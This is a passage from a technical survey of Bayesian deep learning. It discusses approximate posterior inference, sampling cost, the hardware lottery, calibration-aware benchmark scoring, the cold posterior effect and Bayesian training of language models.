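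Dividing each weight's prior variance by the number of inputs to its layer fixes the scale but doesn't show which functions are plausible. Researchers often judge a prior by the forecasts it leads to, but Foong and Burt's team warn in a talk on their work, *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), that unreliable inference makes this hard. Bad forecasts could come from either the prior or the approximation.

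With their more accurate sampler, Izmailov and colleagues could separate the two. On film reviews, three families of priors gave accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%, and the results changed little over a wide range of prior scales. They concluded that the network's architecture matters more than the prior on its weights. They also traced most of the cold posterior effect, an apparent benefit from narrowing the posterior, to the use of altered copies of the training images. A crude prior may therefore do little damage, but if the choice of prior makes so little difference, it is also a poor way to give a network knowledge about the world.

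### What simple approximations cannot represent

Some methods that approximate the posterior with little compute lose one of its basic features. Suppose the training data form two clusters with a wide gap between them. A sensible forecaster is confident near each cluster and less confident in the gap. Foong and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, two popular methods can't represent this pattern properly, however long one trains them.

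One of the methods is Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps switching off random units at prediction time and treats the resulting networks as posterior samples. If the input weights are fixed, the variance of the output at an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $\psi$ sets negative values to zero, $w_i$ is the unit's output weight and $b$ is a constant with its own uncertainty. The variances add because the method treats the weights as independent. Each term is flat on one side and curves upward on the other. A sum of such curves can't have a hump, so the variance in the gap can't exceed the larger of the variances at its two ends. Correlations between the weights could produce a hump, but the approximation ignores them.

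For mean-field Gaussians the theorem is weaker. Along certain lines, the variance between two points can't exceed the sum of the variances at those points. If both variances are close to zero, the network must be nearly certain in between. A better prior or optimizer can't help, because no distribution in the family can combine low variance at both points with high variance between them. The dispute over treating weights as independent is old. MacKay wrote in 1992 that the diagonal approximation was "no good" because the weights are strongly correlated, and Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp replied a year later that variational training would push the weights toward independence.

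Results for deeper networks partly support the reply. The same paper proves that with two hidden layers, both methods can represent any continuous pattern of averages and variances. But ordinary variational training didn't find good solutions. In networks with up to ten hidden layers, both methods were often ten times too confident in the gap. Even when training started from a solution with the right uncertainty, that uncertainty was lost, so the training objective was at least partly responsible.

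They also tested the practical damage on ship propulsion data. Each method started with five labeled examples and added 50 more, always choosing the one it was most uncertain about. A Gaussian process, standing in for exact inference, finished with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the examples were chosen at random. The one-layer mean-field network had an error of 0.94 with its own choices and 0.15 with random ones. Always predicting the average would have given an error of about 1. The network chose no examples from whole clusters in the middle of the data because it was wrongly confident there. With four layers, its choices were about as good as random ones.

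These are regression problems with few inputs, and the theorems don't cover large image classifiers or language models. Still, the results count against the diagonal Gaussian, the least demanding approximation in the cost table, because choosing what to learn next is one of the main uses advocates give for Bayesian deep learning.

### Has sampling caught up?

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling has reached "computational parity" with optimization-based methods. They mean that running a chain from an already optimized network takes about as long as optimizing that network did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. A user who would otherwise train one network therefore needs about twice as much compute. Ten chains started from ten separately trained networks need about as much compute as 20 training runs, while an ordinary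 ensemble of ten networks needs ten.

Their runtime comparison uses airfoil, a small dataset on the noise from aircraft wing sections. One chain of 1,000 samples gave better probability forecasts than a ten-member ensemble. Matching the chain required an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to train, even on ten processor cores. But the network had only three hidden layers of 16 units, with fewer than 700 weights in all. The 7-billion-weight model is about ten million times as large. The chain also needs more compute at prediction time, since 1,000 samples require almost 29 times as many forward passes as 35 networks.

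The results for larger networks come from other studies. The scores below are average log-probabilities of the correct label, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Network and test images | Weights | Alternative | Alternative's score | Sampling score | Other result, alternative against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 | Accuracy 90% against 91% |
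| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 | Accuracy 77% for both |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged weights | −0.56 | −0.31 | Calibration error 0.014 against 0.005 |

The probabilities improve substantially. For the vision transformer, the typical probability (a geometric mean) of the correct label rises from 37% to 46%, although accuracy stays the same. But the table doesn't report computing time, so it supports the claim about quality better than the claim about cost. The comparison in the largest case is with a single network made by averaging weights along the training path, which is easier to beat than an ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer also co-wrote the study behind the other two cases. Another row covers 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 language model, but they acknowledge that most current uses involve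 only millions of parameters.

Sampling takes less compute than it did in 2021 partly because the new samplers are designed to give a less exact answer than the 2021 experiment. They generally skip the accept-or-reject test, and Sommer and Rügamer admit that nobody can guarantee convergence to the true posterior with a realistic amount of compute. The two defend sampling as a better approximation, which is reasonable.

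Exploring distant modes remains an unsolved problem. Each chain mostly stays near the network it started from, so the paper recommends running many parallel chains from different starts. Whether the chains cover the important modes then depends on ordinary training, as in an ensemble.

Storage is a smaller problem for the networks in the table. Sommer and Rügamer advise keeping nearly all samples, except for extremely large networks, because disk space is cheap. They argue that a company able to train a model like GPT-5 could also afford the disks to store many copies of it. That may be true, but the copies must also be in a chip's working memory when the model answers.

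The computation needed for each prediction is harder to dismiss. By their own estimate, a prediction from a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as one from an ordinary network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They expect practitioners to avoid the method until someone finds a good way to distill the samples, or compress them into a smaller set. Compressing them into one network would remove the extra computation, but a network trained only to match the average prediction would output 50% for the small red mushroom without showing that the hypotheses give different predictions. Ten well-chosen networks could preserve those differences, with ten times the usual computation per prediction.

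## Did hardware and software favour point estimates?

The time and money that a computation takes depend on the machine as well as the method. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. If Bayesian deep learning fell behind for this reason, its record is weak evidence about its merits, and a different chip might revive it.

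Hooker's main example is the neural network. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors (CPUs) of the time handled instructions one after another, with a narrow channel to memory. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games and animation, happened to be good at this. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

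Manufacturers now design chips, such as Google's TPU, specifically for neural networks, and this makes it harder for unusual ideas to compete. Hooker cites capsule networks, which were meant to fix weaknesses in image classifiers. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a similar warning about chips optimized for transformers, the networks behind most language models.

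### Where Bayesian computation fits badly

Accelerators such as GPUs and TPUs are most efficient when multiplying large matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, processing 256 training examples together takes 256 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 4.3 billion, multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Rounding does little harm because a gradient estimated from 256 examples is already approximate, so the chip can save time by using 32 or 16 bits per number instead of 64.

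In Markov chain Monte Carlo, each step of a chain starts where the previous step ended, so multiple processors can't compute the steps of one chain at the same time. According to *Parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2013), most people considered long chains impossible to parallelize, although the paper proposed a way around this.

Using the full dataset for every step suits the hardware better than it seems. In the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, each TPU chip processed only 80 training images per step, and all the chips could work on the same gradient at once. But each sample still took tens of thousands of steps in sequence.

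The accept-or-reject test needs more precision than accelerators readily provide. It compares the log-probabilities of two settings of the weights, and each log-probability is a sum over the whole dataset. Sountsov, Carroll and Hoffman (2024), in *Running Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Modern Hardware and Software*, explain that once such a sum exceeds about 16.8 million, storing it as a 32-bit number can introduce an error of one or more. If two settings are equally probable, the sampler should always accept the move, but an error of one in the wrong direction cuts the chance of acceptance to 1/*e*, or 37%. A chain can also land on a setting whose probability the rounding has exaggerated, and the sampler then rejects nearly every move away from it.

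The sum for a language model would be far larger. With a trillion words of training data and an average log-probability of −2 per word, it would be −2 trillion, and neighboring 32-bit numbers of that size are 131,072 apart. Programmers can avoid much of the problem by subtracting the two log-probabilities for each example and then adding up the differences. They can also use 64-bit numbers, which accelerators process more slowly.

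Branching wastes computation too. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 or 64, and all the threads in a group must perform the same operation at the same time. If one chain needs two steps and another in the same group needs only one, both run for two and the GPU discards the extra step. This affects the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a popular version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets the number of steps as it runs.

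Memory is another constraint. Five copies of a 7-billion-weight model nearly fill an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, so an ensemble of ten needs at least two of these accelerators just to hold the weights.

### How samplers perform on GPUs

Despite these problems, some samplers run much faster on a GPU than on a CPU. Sountsov and colleagues fitted a small statistical model of credit risk to 1,000 cases, running 64 chains at once on each kind of processor. In *MC²A*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested graphical models with Gibbs sampling, which updates each variable based on its neighbors. They report speeds relative to a chip of their own design, so the last two rows below are approximate figures, calculated by dividing one of their ratios by another.

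| Computation | Structure | GPU compared with CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 64 chains | Matrix products | 11 times faster |
| NUTS, 64 chains | Matrix products with branching | 13 times faster |
| Gibbs sampling, image with 150,000 variables | Regular grid | About 220 times faster |
| Gibbs sampling, small Bayesian networks | Irregular graph | About 40 times slower |

The two Gibbs results differ so much because of the shape of the graph. On a grid colored like a chessboard, each black square depends only on its white neighbors, so the GPU can update all the black squares at once and then all the white ones. An irregular network has no such pattern, so the GPU has to fetch scattered entries from memory and start many tiny tasks, which can take longer than the arithmetic. The factor of 40 probably overstates the problem for larger networks, since some of the networks tested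 had only five or six variables. The CPU and GPU also ran different software.

The credit-risk comparison leaves out the time Sountsov and colleagues spent tuning the samplers in advance. The GPU's advantage also depends on the number of chains. Statisticians have traditionally run four to eight, one per CPU core, which would leave most of a GPU idle. Sountsov and colleagues argue that accelerators suit Markov chain Monte Carlo well and that statisticians have been slow to use them. More chains produce more samples, but they don't shorten the initial period each chain needs to reach the region of high probability, and that period can be long in a large neural network.

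### Graphical models and neural networks

The hardware lottery explains the decline of graphical models fairly well. Many of them, including the diagnostic networks that Microsoft used in the 1990s, are irregular graphs, so they had little to gain from GPUs. Hardware isn't the whole explanation, because deep networks could also learn from raw sound and text without an expert to draw the graph.

Hardware design explains much less about Bayesian neural networks, since deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference use the same matrix products as ordinary training. Sountsov and colleagues name Bayesian neural networks among the models best suited to TPUs, because most of their computation is matrix multiplication. However, these networks need more of it than ordinary training does. Developers can train an ensemble's members on separate chips, but Papamarkou and colleagues point out that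 even leading companies have trouble finding enough GPUs to train a single large model.

Counting passes through the data also gives a comparison that doesn't depend on hardware. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took over 120,000 times as many passes as an ordinary network, and an ensemble took 50 times as many. A chip that made every pass ten times faster would leave those ratios unchanged. Unsuitable hardware therefore accounts for only a small part of the lag in Bayesian neural networks, mostly by making samplers with an accept-or-reject test awkward to run.

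This conclusion is uncertain. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Researchers might have invented better samplers if their hardware had suited sampling. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of benchmarks, like hardware, can favor one method over another by accident.

### Bayesian software

Software can hold back an idea in the same way. Hooker notes that LISP and Prolog, which AI researchers favored until the mid-1990s, suited logic but were cumbersome for neural networks. Software was less of an obstacle for Bayesian deep learning, which could use the tools of ordinary deep learning. Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX offer automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from the code that defines the model. Early Bayesian software mostly relied on Gibbs sampling, and gradient-based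 methods became popular as automatic differentiation spread.

Sountsov and colleagues write a basic version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a few dozen lines of JAX, and one more command runs many chains in parallel. Lao, Suter and colleagues (2020) describe a library, *tfp.mcmc*, that runs 100 parallel chains when a user supplies 100 starting points. Papamarkou and colleagues list seven packages that add Bayesian methods to deep learning frameworks. These include Pyro, a probabilistic programming language built on PyTorch, and TyXe, which can apply priors and inference methods to arbitrary networks. Papamarkou and colleagues still consider a Bayesian approach more work than a standard one.

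Above all, the field lacks a default recipe. Someone training an ordinary network can copy an optimizer and settings that have worked for thousands of other people. Someone training a Bayesian network must also choose a prior and an approximation, and using a sampler adds choices such as the step size, the noise level and the number of chains. Sommer and Rügamer, who are otherwise optimistic about sampling, report that stochastic-gradient samplers are highly sensitive to such settings and that users have little guidance on how to choose them. It is also hard to tell when a sampler has run long enough. A standard check compares the weights in different chains, but the weights can differ even when two chains have found the same network with its neurons in a different order.

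Sommer and Rügamer also find no mature software for storing, compressing and running the sampled networks. They observe that practitioners often use approximate Bayesian methods only in their crudest form, because refinements tend to add settings that need tuning.

Poor software is partly a result of low adoption, because developers put more effort into tools that many people already use. A software package for the Laplace approximation, released in 2021, is a rough test of how much software matters by itself. It lets users keep their existing training recipe, yet adoption of Bayesian deep learning was still sluggish three years later. Better software would probably have won over some users with small and medium-sized networks, who could run the extra computation, but it would not have made an ensemble of large language models affordable.

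### Chips built for sampling

Some researchers would rather change the hardware. Vikash Mansinghka made an early case for this in 2009. Papamarkou and colleagues cite his work when they suggest that dedicated hardware could do for Bayesian deep learning what TPUs did for ordinary networks.

Many of the newer proposals rely on physics to supply the randomness. A physical system at a fixed temperature spends more time in states with low energy. In suitable units, the probability of a state $w$ is proportional to $e^{-E(w)}$, where $E(w)$ is its energy. Suppose engineers could build a circuit whose states represent the weights of a network and whose energy is

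$$E(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w).$$

The circuit's natural fluctuations would then visit each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability, so measuring the circuit from time to time would produce samples. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (2023) outlines such a device for Bayesian neural networks. The voltages on a set of capacitors represent the weights and vary with electrical noise. Without further input, the voltages sample from the prior, and an additional network can push them toward the posterior. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues more generally that chips of this kind could make sampling more efficient.

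Most of the impressive numbers for sampling hardware are estimates. In simulation, Zhao and colleagues' digital chip ran at over 1,000 times the speed of a GPU on small irregular networks but only 1.4 times on the regular grid. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) reports a theoretical energy saving of about ten million times for a network of the kind used in image generators. Its statement that "the remaining work is engineering" doesn't specify how much engineering may be needed.

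*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes using probabilistic bits, which switch randomly between 0 and 1 with an adjustable probability, for the random steps in diffusion models. It argues that today's models use very simple random steps because of the hardware they run on, a hardware lottery inside mainstream deep learning. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (2026) demonstrates a physical computer with continuous states, which are relevant here because network weights are also continuous.

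However, even a very good source of randomness would do little to speed up sampling for a large neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes only one random push per sample and spends nearly all its computation on slopes, so a chip that supplied the push instantly would save almost no time. Randomness accounts for more of the work in some graph problems. In one that Zhao and colleagues examined, sampling operations were about 30% of the total, so making them instantaneous would make the whole computation about 1.4 times faster. To do better, a physical sampler would also have to calculate the energy $E(w)$, which depends on how well the network fits every training example.

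Hooker estimates that a next-generation chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, or 10 to 20 years if the hardware uses new materials. Manufacturers recover that investment only if demand lasts for more than three years, so developing a chip for a method with few users is risky.

### Why amortized inference fits existing chips

Amortized inference needs no special hardware. The network trains on small batches by ordinary gradient descent, without an accept-or-reject test, and has only one set of weights to store and run. It should therefore work with any chip or library that works for ordinary deep learning.

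The training data can be harder to produce, because a scientific simulator may be slow and its code may branch in ways that suit a CPU better than a GPU. But simulated cases don't depend on one another, so thousands of processors can generate them at once, unlike the steps of a Markov chain, which must run in sequence.

The same reasoning applies to the Scientist AI. Averaging over many hypotheses from the Explainer would multiply the computation for each answer, as an ensemble does, but the extra computation consists of forward passes, which accelerators already perform for chatbots. Unsuitable chips are therefore unlikely to delay the Scientist AI for long, though the amount of computation required could.

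## Why did better uncertainty rarely raise benchmark scores?

Most machine learning benchmarks rank models by accuracy, the share of test questions they get right. Accuracy depends only on which answer a model assigns the highest probability, so even very inaccurate probabilities don't lower its score if the correct answer still ranks first.

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Model A assigns 99% confidence to every answer, so it is badly overconfident, since only 80% are right. Model B assigns 95% confidence to 700 answers, of which 665 (95%) are right, and 45% confidence to the other 300, of which 135 (45%) are right, so it is calibrated.

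Now suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs four, and abstaining earns nothing. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of answering is

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 80%. Model A claims 99% every time, so it answers everything and scores 800 − 4 × 200 = 0. Model B answers only the 700 questions it is 95% sure about and scores 665 − 4 × 35 = 525.

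| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 19 points | 0 |
| Average log-probability given to the outcome (right or wrong) | −0.93 | −0.35 |
| Points if it answers everything | 0 | 0 |
| Points if it abstains when unsure | 0 | 525 |

Calibration alone would not have earned those points. A third model that got 800 right and assigned 80% confidence to every answer would also be calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't show which questions to skip.

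Some methods improve calibration without changing accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident networks, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Developers choose the constant using data held back from training. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the network gives the same answers.

### Deep ensembles and unfamiliar data

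Deep ensembles improve both accuracy and the predicted probabilities, which helps explain why they became the method others tried to beat. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of up to ten networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The last column of the table below converts the average log-probability into the typical probability assigned to the correct label.

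| Networks | Top answer wrong | Average log-probability of the correct label | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | −0.96 | 38% |
| 2 | 20.5% | −0.87 | 42% |
| 5 | 19.1% | −0.81 | 45% |
| 10 | 18.7% | −0.79 | 45% |

The second network cut the error rate by 1.7 percentage points, and the tenth cut it by about 0.05. Each takes as much computation as the first.

The same paper compared ensembles of five with Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression datasets. The ensembles' probabilities were better or about as good on all ten, but their point predictions were slightly worse on some. On a dataset of building energy use, the ensemble had a better log loss (1.38 against 1.99, where lower is better) but a larger typical error (2.09 against 1.66, though the margins of error overlap). A leaderboard that ranked methods by typical error would have put dropout first on this dataset.

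Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Dropout still produced very confident predictions for some of the letters, whereas the ensemble's predictions became less confident as it included more networks. An accuracy test can't measure this difference, because a network trained only to label digits has no correct label for a letter.

Ordinary test sets closely resemble the training data, so much of the value of good uncertainty estimates doesn't show up on them. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) therefore tested models on data that grew steadily less like the training data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to photographs at five levels of intensity, and also used text and advertising data. They compared temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles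 of ten networks against ordinary networks.

Every method became less accurate and less calibrated as the images became more corrupted. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply on heavily corrupted ones. Ensembles held up best, and an ensemble of five networks provided most of the benefit. On handwritten digits, variational inference gave the best probabilities once the digits were heavily rotated or moved sideways, but someone choosing a method by its score on the ordinary test would have rejected it because it had the lowest accuracy there.

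A better posterior doesn't always handle unfamiliar data better, as the very accurate one that Izmailov and colleagues computed showed on corrupted photographs.

A competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference measured the quality of approximations directly, by scoring entries on how closely they matched that accurate posterior's predictions. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) reports that all the winning entries covered several modes of the posterior. Deep ensembles do too, and the organizers concluded that researchers should stop treating them as a non-Bayesian alternative. But matching the posterior is only useful if the posterior predicts well, and by then researchers disputed whether it did.

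### The cold posterior dispute

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that the posterior of a deep network made worse predictions than a single ordinary network. They could improve it by making it more confident than Bayes' rule allows. To do this, one raises the posterior to a power:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

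The number $T$ is called the temperature (not the same as the constant in temperature scaling). At $T = 1$ this is the true posterior, and lower temperatures give a "cold" posterior. If two hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 60% and 40%, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Cooling to $T = 1/10$ raises 1.5 to the tenth power, so the odds become about 58 to 1 and the first hypothesis has a probability of 98%. This has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior to match.

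Their main experiment used a 20-layer image classifier and the CIFAR-10 photographs. A stochastic-gradient sampler made 1,500 passes through the training data and collected 27 networks. At $T = 1$ the average of these networks was 88.2% accurate, while a single ordinary network, trained for 200 passes, reached 92.2%. When the researchers cooled the posterior far enough, the sampled networks beat the ordinary one. A network that classified film reviews also did best when cooled, at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling improved calibration in both cases, so the true posterior was worse even at calibration, which is supposed to justify using it.

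Wenzel and colleagues first looked for a fault in their own sampler. They generated artificial data from the prior of a small network, a case in which the true posterior must give the best predictions on average. On this data, the sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and $T = 1$ was best. In the larger networks, changing the batch size didn't remove the effect, and their extrapolation suggested that collecting infinitely many samples wouldn't either.

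The prior seemed a more likely cause. Each random network drawn from it tended to assign the same few classes to all the photographs. However, making the Gaussian prior wider or narrower didn't solve the problem. The effect also grew stronger in larger networks, a bad sign for scaling up the method.

They then found that many earlier papers had already used cold posteriors, in two cases by accident. They knew of no published deep network that performed well at $T = 1$. They questioned the use of approximating the true posterior more accurately if it is poor.

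The main reply concerns data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped and shifted the photographs. A photograph and its mirror image may together provide more information than one photograph, though they are not independent observations. The usual calculation averages the log-likelihood over all the altered versions, so they count together as one observation. If they should count as five, the calculation gives the data too little weight, and cooling the posterior partly corrects this. One of the earlier papers had used a temperature of 1/5 for roughly this reason.

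Izmailov and colleagues found that without augmentation, networks did nearly as well as possible at $T = 1$, and that cooling could even hurt.

A second reply is that the likelihood is wrong. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) points out that the creators of standard image collections select pictures with clear labels. Suppose three people label each picture independently, and the collection keeps only those on which all three agree. If each person chooses a given label with probability $p$, all three choose it with probability $p^3$, so Bayes' rule counts the picture three times without any artificial cooling. Papamarkou and colleagues cite a related explanation, that the usual likelihood treats the labels as noisier than they are. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes a prior that favors confident predictions and nearly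 matches the performance of a cold posterior.

By 2026 Sommer and Rügamer were listing the cold posterior effect among the field's outdated misconceptions, which goes a little too far. Augmentation can't explain the result for film reviews, because that network didn't use any. Wenzel and colleagues also saw the effect after removing augmentation and similar tricks from the image classifier, although they described that test as slightly inconclusive.

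The replies defend Bayes' rule fairly well by tracing the poor predictions to wrong assumptions about the data, but they also point to a practical disadvantage of computing a posterior. Raising a posterior to a power changes its width without moving its peak, so the best single setting of the weights is the same at every temperature. Someone who trains an ordinary network can therefore misjudge how much evidence an altered photograph provides and still get the same point estimate, while the same mistake worsens predictions made from a posterior. Augmentation is also a standard way to raise accuracy on image benchmarks, so Bayesian researchers had to either give it up or find a likelihood that accounts for it.

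### Would a larger network have been a better investment?

Papamarkou and colleagues concede that a developer may do better to use extra computation for a more accurate network than for uncertainty estimates. That argument is stronger if a larger network also provides better uncertainty estimates.

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether a larger network could match an ensemble by doubling the number of filters, the pattern detectors in an image network. Doing this in every layer roughly quadruples the weights and computation. The larger networks were no more accurate or better calibrated on moderately or heavily corrupted images. Five networks were enough for most of an ensemble's benefit, so an ensemble gave better results for a similar amount of computation.

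*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion, that one larger network can reproduce an ensemble's gains in both uncertainty and robustness. Ensembles did about as well on unfamiliar data as their accuracy on familiar data would predict, and the variety among their members added little. The disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. The 2022 paper compares ensembles with single networks that are about equally accurate, whereas Ovadia and colleagues tried one fixed increase in network size, which may have been too small to match the ensemble's accuracy.

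For most developers, the 2022 result is a good reason to choose the larger network, which is simpler to run and improves the headline score. Its uncertainty estimates also improve along with its accuracy. An ensemble still has the advantage of showing where its members disagree, but no accuracy benchmark measures that.

Better uncertainty can even come with a worse headline score. In one experiment that Sommer and Rügamer cite, researchers fine-tuned part of a Llama 3 language model. Sampling raised its score for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.80 to 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But its loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40, so it predicted the text less well.

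The value of good uncertainty estimates depends on how serious a mistake is. The table below uses model B again and varies the penalty for a wrong answer. The last column gives the accuracy that a model like A, which answers every question, would need to match B's score.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more confident than | Model B's score | Accuracy an overconfident model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
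| 0 | 0% | 800 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 630 | 81.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 525 | 90.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 350 | 93.5% |

With no penalty, even a tiny gain in accuracy raises the score more than perfect calibration would. With a penalty of one point, a developer could make up for A's overconfidence by raising its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which a larger network might well achieve. With a penalty of four, A's error rate would have to fall by more than half. Most benchmarks correspond to the first row, while medical diagnosis and the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose are closer to the last two rows.

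In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) observes that Bayesian researchers often compare methods by accuracy or log-likelihood on held-out data. He argues that they should instead ask how useful an approximate posterior is for making decisions, and that the answer will vary with the dataset and the decision.

Good decision benchmarks are hard to design, though. An obvious candidate is active learning, in which a model chooses which examples to have labeled next. Farquhar warns that the chosen examples are not a representative sample, and that this bias can help or hurt a model for reasons unrelated to its posterior. Researchers can reduce the bias, but the usual tests don't correct for it.

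### Do benchmarks now penalize confident errors?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks help keep language models overconfident. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model should always guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it reviews give no credit for answering "I don't know."

They propose telling the model in advance that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and that each wrong answer will lose it $t/(1-t)$ points. For a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 0.8/0.2 = 4 points, as in the example of models A and B. They want the main benchmarks that developers already compete on to use this scoring, because if it were used only in a separate test for hallucinations, the other benchmarks would still reward guessing.

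OpenAI illustrated the problem in a 2025 post about the paper by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's figures, with penalties of one and four points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Score per 100 questions, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
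| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −276 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −82 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Some newer benchmarks take confidence into account. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, reports calibration error next to accuracy, but people mostly quote the accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a set of 6,000 factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its main score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts a point for each wrong one, with no penalty for abstaining. When it came out, only three of the models tested scored above zero. This penalty is still mild, since a model gains on average by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure.

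These scoring rules give developers more reason to produce good uncertainty estimates, but not to use any particular method. A developer can train an ordinary network to output "I don't know" or adjust its confidence afterwards, and neither requires a posterior. Bayesian methods would have a better chance in tests that penalize confident errors on unfamiliar kinds of data, where temperature scaling did poorly in the experiments by Ovadia and colleagues.

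## Have Bayesian methods caught up on large language models?

In 2024 Papamarkou and colleagues observed that few researchers had tried Bayesian methods on language models. Since then, a few groups have trained language models from scratch with a distribution over all the weights. A larger number start from a model someone else trained and put a distribution over a small set of added weights.

Pretraining already produces fairly good probabilities, which is one reason not to make it Bayesian. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text, and on average it scores best when its probabilities match the real frequencies. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) cite findings by OpenAI and others that large pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated, but that models fine-tuned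 to follow instructions are not. Part of that fine-tuning is preference training, which rewards the answers people rate highly. That reward doesn't require accurate probabilities, and raters may well prefer a confident answer. Fine-tuning for a specific task also tends to use little data, which makes overconfidence worse. Yang and colleagues therefore see a clearer case for Bayesian fine-tuning than for Bayesian pretraining.

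### Training from scratch with IVON

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and most developers of language models use Adam or its variant AdamW. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, present a Bayesian replacement called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It performs variational inference with a diagonal Gaussian, so each weight has a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. IVON also keeps a running average $g$ of the gradient and a running estimate $h$ of the curvature of the loss. Each training step goes as follows:

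1. Draw a random setting of the weights, $\theta$, from the current Gaussian.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the loss at $\theta$, using a small batch of examples.
3. Estimate the curvature from that gradient: $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$.
4. Update the two running averages:

$$g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g$$

$$h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta_2)^2\,\frac{(h-\hat h)^2}{h+\delta}$$

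5. Move the mean, then recompute the standard deviation:

$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{\bar g + \delta m}{h+\delta}, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h+\delta)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\bar g$ is $g$ corrected for having started at zero, and $\delta$ is the usual penalty on large weights, which acts as the prior. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples.

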